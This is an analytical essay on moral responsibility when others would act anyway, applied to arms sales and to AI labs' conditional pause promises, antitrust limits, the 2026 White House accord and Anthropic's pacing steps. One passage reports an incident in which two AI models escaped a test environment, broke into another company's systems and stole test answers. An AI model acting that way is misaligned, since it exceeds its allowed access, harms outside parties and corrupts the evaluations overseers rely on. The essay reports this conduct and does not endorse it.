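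Glover first deals with a different claim, that one person makes only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they want to do it again but have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, under which each of a hundred such acts causes a hundredth of any noticeable harm they cause together. Each bandit therefore does as much harm on the second raid as on the first.

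This does not answer the weapons scientist's argument. If a 101st bandit were waiting outside the village to replace anyone who dropped out, a bandit who stayed at home would no longer save the villagers a single bean. The scientist claims that his choice, too, makes no difference at all.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not change the scientist's conclusion, according to Glover. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must include every feature of the act that affects its results. Here, that includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused it. If everyone in that position took the job, the outcome would be no worse than if they all refused.

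Glover has more hope of finding an answer in side effects:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who replaces him might never have done.
- A refusal on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues.
- Someone who has refused can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.
- Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly has to deceive his employer continually, and may find it hard to keep the deceit out of the rest of his life.

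These effects often decide the matter, but Glover admits that they don't always. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work may have little influence to lose and a lot to gain. Glover thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should then accept the defence, though he adds that it might sometimes be better not to say so in print.

### Harm with more than enough causes

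An act can also make no difference because someone else is doing the same thing. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), X and Y shoot a man at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

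This requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit says Y should do it. The poisoned man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so X is the whole group and the real murderer.

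Arms sales resemble the double shooting when several countries supply the same regime and any one country's supply would be enough. The resemblance is weaker when one country sells and another is only ready to sell, because the two have not armed the regime together.

Taken literally, Parfit's test for the group excludes replaceable sellers in both situations, just as it excludes Astaire. The regime alone is the smallest group that could prevent the harm, because it could choose not to use the weapons. Anyone who wants to hold the sellers responsible needs a wider definition of the group, such as everyone who knowingly contributes.

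### Whether one contribution makes an expected difference

Other philosophers argue that individuals can make a difference even in large groups. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised and killed. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one after every sale. Kagan concludes that a consequentialist can condemn the purchase if the chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the customer's pleasure in eating it.

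Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* that the chance of making a difference is often too small for this reply to work, partly because supply chains contain buffers. As the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains the point, someone who knows about these buffers may be justifiably confident that sales are far from the level that would change an order. If a customer had good reason to put the chance of changing an order at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 25, the expected effect would fall to a fortieth of a chicken, and the pleasure of the meal might outweigh it.

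A defender of Kagan can answer that buffers do not change the average effect of a sale. If 1,000 fewer sales eventually mean 1,000 fewer chickens, each sale still accounts for one chicken on average, however unevenly the effects are spread. That is a good reply for customers who have no idea where the threshold is, but not for those who have reason to believe they are far from it.

Julia Nefsky, who published a reply to Kagan in 2011, is sceptical of the whole approach. She objects that people in these situations have either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very small difference. Kagan acknowledges that his argument about triggers does not cover every case. If a thousand people each flip a switch that increases the current through a torture victim by an amount too small to feel, perhaps no single switch triggers anything. He thinks consequentialists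 can deal with such cases too, but only with a more complicated argument. Parfit thinks pain can get slightly worse without the victim being able to tell.

Whoever is right about this, expected value does not defeat the replaceable seller's excuse. Kagan's calculation assumes that a customer who stays away reduces total sales by one. If another customer buys that chicken instead, total sales stay the same and the expected difference is zero. The calculation counts against a replaceable person only if the replacement is uncertain or incomplete. Suppose a regime orders 10,000 rifles, and there is a 90 per cent chance that another exporter will fill the whole order if the first refuses. Refusing would still reduce the number of rifles the regime gets by 1,000 on average, so the first exporter can use the rival to excuse only nine tenths of the harm.

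### Three answers to the exporter

The "others will do it anyway" defence is hardest to rebut when an arms exporter is certain that a rival would deliver the same weapons on the same day.

A consequentialist will accept the defence that others would do the harm anyway if that is true and there are no side effects. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a blog post, argues that it is pointless to try to cooperate with people who are certain to do the harm anyway, and that they are the ones at fault. In practice there usually are side effects. For example, a government that sells arms to a regime makes the regime look more respectable, and it can hardly urge other governments to stop selling to it.

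This answer has a problem if the rival reasons the same way. Two exporters in a stag hunt might both wish the regime had no weapons but correctly expect each other to sell. By the consequentialist's standard, neither sale is wrong, although together they produce an outcome that both exporters think is bad. The post accepts that a moral theory has a problem if people can follow it successfully and still do harm together. Parfit's partial remedy is that anyone who could have persuaded the others to do better should have done so. An exporter who never tried to arrange a joint embargo would then have acted wrongly, but exporters who had no means of persuading each other would still have done nothing wrong.

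People who think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can reject the defence outright. On their view, the exporter who arms the regime does something worse than one who refuses and fails to stop a rival from arming it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. The principle is easiest to accept when the substitute would do exactly the same harm, because refusing then leaves the victims no worse off.

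If the rival would sell deadlier weapons, however, an exporter that refuses to sell keeps its own hands clean but leaves the victims worse off. Glover compares this attitude with that of an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold of her she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. The comparison is unfair to Williams, who thinks Jim should probably shoot. But if the principle can be overridden when enough is at stake, anyone who relies on it has to say how much is enough.

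In *What Pedro Could Do*, Woodard raises a different objection. If what people do matters more than what they allow, it is unclear why Jim should apply this distinction to his own acts and not to Pedro's. Jim would also face the same choice between doing and allowing if a runaway trolley, rather than Pedro, were about to kill the twenty captives unless he shot one of them, yet that case would feel different. Woodard suggests that the difference is that Pedro, unlike a trolley, could choose to let everyone go. The rival exporter, like Pedro, could choose to refuse.

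This leads to the view that people should judge an act by the pattern of action it belongs to. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003), Woodard argues that people can have a reason to play their part in a good joint action even if the others will not play theirs. If all exporters refused, the regime would go without weapons, so each has some reason to refuse, whatever the others do. This view also explains what is wrong with the two exporters who each wait for the other.

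*Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* (Dietz 2023) shows that acting on pattern-based reasons can be disastrous. Two rescuers each choose between plans A and B. If both choose B, they save everyone in danger. If both choose A, they save a hundred people, and if they choose differently, everyone dies. A rescuer who knows that the other has chosen A should obviously choose A. But if the reason to join a pattern grows with the pattern's value, then once enough people are in danger, the reason to choose B will outweigh the hundred lives, and everyone will die. Considering only what others actually do does not solve the problem. Jim would be joining a massacre, and if it were large enough, his reason to stay out of it would outweigh the lives he could save by taking part.

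Dietz solves this by letting the consequences of a person's own act override the pattern when those consequences are serious enough. An exporter with an exact substitute should normally refuse, since he loses little besides the profit. An exporter whose rival would sell something far deadlier may have to make the sale. On this view, "someone worse would do it" is a much better defence than "someone else would do it", and George's decision depends on how much more harm his keen rival would do.

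## Promises to slow down if rivals do

An arms exporter who wants nobody to supply a regime can offer to stop if the other exporters do. AI companies have begun to make similar offers. A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do never has to let them get ahead, which removes the usual objection to slowing down.

### How a conditional promise changes the game

At a risk of 3 per cent, the worked example with two developers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 0.8 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3.4 and leaves its rival with −0.6. Each developer could promise to hold back until it finds the other racing, and then to race too. If it could detect racing at once, it would lose nothing by promising this. It would get 3 if the other made and kept the same promise and 0.8 if not, the same as if both had raced from the start.

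In practice, cheating takes time to discover. Suppose that a developer needs a quarter of the race to notice cheating and that payoffs build up evenly over time. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the promise | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0.45, 1.45 |
| **A races** | 1.45, 0.45 | 0.8, 0.8 |

This is now a stag hunt, a coordination problem that the developers can solve by trusting each other. A should keep its promise if it is more than 18 per cent sure that B will.

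The promise stops working if cheating stays hidden for more than about 85 per cent of the race. At 90 per cent, a cheater gets a payoff of 3.14 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A penalty of 0.2 would reduce the payoff to 2.94 and make honesty the best response to an honest rival, so a penalty can make up for slow detection.

The developers also need a shared measure of speed. A company that postpones a release but keeps training the next model has slowed down by one measure but not another. If each company waits for the other to slow down first, neither will, so they need an agreed signal to start. Finally, the arrangement has to be legal.

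A conditional promise to slow down reveals little about the company that makes it, because a company that is sure its rivals will never slow down can make the promise without risk. Steps that make the condition easier to meet, such as letting outsiders check how fast the company is developing AI, are better evidence of sincerity.

### Pause clauses in safety policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no lab could be confident the others would pause too. The letter was a request, so a company that ignored it broke no promise.

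Companies then set their own conditions for pausing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk, the highest in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Each promise applies to one company, whatever its rivals do. A company would break its promise by continuing past the threshold without the safeguards, but it also judges whether it has reached the threshold.

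An incident in July 2026 showed how much that matters. Two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts believed the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype.

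There is also some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were given days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with months in the past, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

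Both reports rely largely on unnamed insiders, and a shorter test is not always worse. But automation does not fully answer the complaint, since one tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. None of this shows what OpenAI would have done without rivals, though it fits the game-theory models in which close competitors give up safety for speed.

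Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has explicitly allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This clause contains a threat to race if a rival does, but no promise to slow down if the rival does. The threat could discourage carelessness, because a rival gains less from cutting corners if OpenAI will do the same. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least cautious developer could lower standards everywhere with one careless release.

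Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In June, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if Anthropic's closest rivals did the same and could prove it. It argued that a company pausing alone would only change which company was in the lead.

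Anthropic would go back on this if it continued after its rivals had verifiably stopped, although "we expect" is closer to a forecast than a promise. The condition is also very hard to meet. Anthropic wants several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. A single developer abroad could prevent that. Anthropic also says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and nobody has yet settled any of the three.

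### From the staff statement to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan lists Amodei among those who signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

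The statement isn't binding, so its signatories can keep racing without breaking it. They asked for a way to verify a slowdown, without which a conditional promise is worth little. Sam Altman said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios.

Amodei published a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps, and he made only the first of them a unilateral commitment:

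| Step | Who acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic at once, and other companies if governments require it | Nothing, for Anthropic |
| Common safety standards and limits on speed | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Rivals' agreement and, for some measures, government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Ways to verify compliance |

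Embedded evaluators are outsiders, such as METR's staff, who have much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would be the first to know if Anthropic broke this commitment by refusing or withdrawing access.

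Existing reports cannot serve this purpose. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The second step is the conditional promise itself. Amodei says that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, and that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Taking enough time is a standard of care, which is harder to measure than a limit on computing power. Two companies could both claim to meet it while moving at quite different speeds.

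According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed within hours. Their agreement matters because companies in a stag hunt need to know that the others also want to slow down. But endorsing an essay does not commit a company to any particular speed, so it is unclear what would count as going back on it.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

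Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law on such agreements, forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test known as the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Felstead, who wrote before the lawsuit, explains that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, which is a standard example of a *per se* violation.

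How great the legal danger is depends on the design. The most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if one model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests the following legal risks:

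| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor who tests everyone's models | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Very low |

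Without legislation, the features that make a conditional promise work also make it legally dangerous, because commitment, notification, verification and a penalty for cheating are all evidence of an agreement between the companies. The plaintiffs in the September case must show that an agreement exists, which may be difficult if they have only public statements. But "I will slow down if you do" resembles an offer, and a rival's public approval could look like an acceptance.

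Courts may not accept safety as a defence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy. A company could answer that the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not its customers, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by an evaluation. But the company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from testing safety jointly and sharing information.

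The Associated Press reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can test their own models more carefully without consulting anyone but risk breaking antitrust law if they negotiate a common speed. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because it could become a cover for ordinary collusion. He considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

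### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
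2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows for later laws. None of its four layers depends on what rivals do, so it is not a conditional promise, and it doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI. A company without an external auditor would clearly fall short of the accord, but one that hired an undemanding auditor might still meet it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is still fair.

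Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

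### Slowing down without waiting for rivals

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The first is an experimental waiting period (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

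A fixed 14-day wait has a small effect while each generation of models takes months to build, but a much larger one if AI speeds up the work. If each new model must help build the next, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent when a generation takes four months, and by nearly half when it takes one. However fast the work becomes, there can be at most 26 generations a year. This is why Amodei can call the wait a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

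The limit is looser than this arithmetic suggests, because older models can keep helping with the research in the meantime. Anthropic would break the promise by using a new model for capabilities work on the tenth day, or by deciding too readily that a model doesn't advance the frontier. Outsiders could discover either breach only through the embedded evaluators.

The second step was to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will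 extend it if necessary. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But it may delay the model's release by less than six weeks, since researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. Anthropic will have kept its promise once training begins in January, whereas a December start would have broken it. The company has not promised a similar delay for the model after that.

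Neither step depends on rivals, so they are stronger evidence of intent than June's conditional promise. They also weaken the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone, at least for slowdowns of a few weeks. But they are easier to reverse than a law. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. In the same essay, he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development.

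### Incumbents, referees and racers

Some critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", because a slowdown protects the companies already at the frontier from challengers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The charge is plausible on its face, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one.

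According to Lawfare, Amodei's answer on costs is that the rules should be lighter for smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. This helps a company that never intends to compete there, but not one that wants to catch up. Whether that company can catch up depends on what the rule limits. Leaders keep their lead if every developer may grow only at the same rate, but followers can draw level if the rule holds back only the most advanced systems, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

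Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-protection. He wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, strongly agrees with him on both. Even a commercial motive would not prove the proposals wrong. Gan's three companies all profit from a common rule that also lowers the risk of disaster.

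Karpf objects more to who is in charge, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. This is a strong objection to the accord, since the companies that must meet its standards also set them. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which gives outsiders access and includes a call for legislation, although Anthropic's restraint remains voluntary until Congress acts.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they also cited the pause commitments it dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist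 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

In an essay twelve days later, Amodei defends the company's record, writing that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage. The six-week delay is an example of it doing so, but it does not replace the promise Anthropic gave up in February to stop at a known level of danger even if its rivals kept going.

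## How the race is explained to the public

Most people hear about AI development through comparisons with something familiar, not through payoff tables. Each comparison keeps some parts of the game theory and drops others, so someone who pictures a sprint will look for different solutions from someone who pictures an overgrazed pasture.

### Six comparisons

The simplest comparison is a sprint. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The comparison conveys the competition but not the danger, since a runner's speed endangers nobody else and a runner who slows down just loses. It also assumes a finishing line. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, asks who "won" the electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now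 has electricity. An essay from the Lowy Institute also denies that AI has "a clear end point or a shiny medal for first place". The comparison is therefore fair only if a lead in AI is decisive, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Others compare AI to nuclear weapons. "This really feels like we're entering an atomic arms race moment," John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar. The comparison captures the rivals' fear of each other, the choices they make year after year, and a disaster that could destroy both. It also reminds people that enemies can negotiate, and Strand doubts that any limits on AI will hold until governments and companies negotiate. But the comparison leaves out the companies and any disaster caused by developing AI rather than by an attack.

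In 2026, Axios ran the headline "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma". The prisoners' story preserves the game's payoffs and explains how sensible choices can lead to a result that nobody wants. But the prisoners choose once, in separate cells, so they can't watch or respond to each other. The story also assumes that confessing is always the better choice, whereas Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Finally, the story leaves out bystanders, who would want both prisoners to confess, while bystanders to an AI race have good reason to want restraint.

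In the tragedy of the commons, herdsmen overgraze a shared pasture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) doesn't use the pasture analogy but describes a similar structure, in which "each nation's sprint for advantage guarantees collective vulnerability." The analogy captures the risk each developer imposes on everyone else, and it allows for many players. It leaves out the contest, because a herdsman gains nothing by adding a cow before his neighbour does. Grass also thins gradually, so the herdsmen can see the damage and cut back, but an AI disaster might give no such warning.

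Rendall and colleagues write that striving to reach AGI first "risks a race to the bottom on safety practices". The phrase describes how developers lower their standards in response to one another, but not what they gain by doing so. It also suggests that standards must fall all the way, but in the Armstrong model, a developer that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. Rendall and colleagues add that regulation can sometimes control such a race within a country, but less easily between countries.

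In Amodei's "race to the top," competition makes companies more careful, because when one company's careful practices attract recruits, its rivals copy them. This resembles one case in Han and colleagues' model, a long race in which inspectors often catch unsafe developers and safe developers take their customers. The phrase leaves out another case in the same model, in which unsafe work is usually the better strategy when the prize can be won soon.

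| Comparison | Payoffs | Repeated choice | Shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | Only the prize for coming first | No | No |
| Nuclear arms race | Fear of falling behind | Yes | Only if someone attacks |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All four outcomes | No | No |
| Tragedy of the commons | Private gain and shared cost | Yes | Yes, but gradual |
| Race to the bottom | Unexplained | Yes | Implied |
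| Race to the top | A reward for being careful | Yes | No |

None of the six combines a prize for being first with a disaster that development itself can cause.

### How the race became a standard claim in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation that draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies and officials soon began to cite China in support of quite different policies:

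| Year | Who | Claim | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public money for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | The United States was not prepared for China's progress | Five times the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
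| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |

The evidence for these claims varied in quality. The State Council's plan is a real document with a stated goal. Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project is much more doubtful, since one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, but a rival's existence does not show that looser copyright rules would help beat it.

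According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry at first used the race mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. More recently, the race has also become an argument for subsidies, public investment and export controls. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often appealed to rivalry between nations. One company head warned senators not to copy China's regulations. Zuckerberg had argued against restrictions because Chinese competitors worked under different rules, so China has been used as an example of both too much regulation and too little.

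Presidents have also drawn opposite conclusions from the belief that there is an AI race. What a country should do depends on what winning means. Biden's officials restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good. Under Trump, David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

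Both accounts come from critics of the industry. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for two of the research groups that appear to have influenced Biden's policy. The testimony and documents are public, so readers can check who said what, but motives are harder to establish. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely fear China, and a claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it.

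### The case that the rivalry is real

ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) argued that it was only a matter of time before China matched or overtook American capabilities. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. Defenders of the race framing can also point out that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, and that a government with a secret project would not announce it.

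Transformer bases its answer on what the Chinese state has published and built. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would require. The lack of pooling is better evidence than speeches, because computing power on that scale would be hard to hide. But it reflects only current policy, which the government could change.

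The two sides agree on more than the word "race" suggests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and use in physical machines. If he is right, the rivalry is real but has no single finishing line. It looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms compete for profits year after year, than a contest that ends with the first superintelligence.

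A few people think a faster race would be safer. An essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between states more stable. This could be true if the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when each side must guess how close the other is. Hurrying would shorten that period, but it would also leave less time to learn how to control AGI.

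### Whether talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that talk of a race is dangerous in itself. When one government talks about winning, a rival may expect it to hurry and then hurry too, which confirms the first government's fears. The paper warned that a race, or even the belief in one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. It also looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

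Public talk about a race can affect what the players do only if their choices depend on what they expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, each side races whatever it expects, so talk makes no difference. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talk can determine whether they race. In the worked example with a 7 per cent risk from each racer, a developer holds back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. If speeches in the rival's capital lower its confidence from 70 to 50 per cent, it races, and the rival then has good reason to race too.

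Two more conditions apply. The government that hears the speeches must have been holding back to begin with, and it must take them as evidence of what the other country will do rather than as lobbying by companies that want contracts.

Some events since 2018 fit the argument. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses reinforce each other. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published a plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists. That October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety,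 despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Other evidence counts against a strong version of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, who wrote in 2025 that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". If so, eight years of race talk had not produced the race it described. He added that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies, which have commercial reasons to compete whatever anyone says about China.

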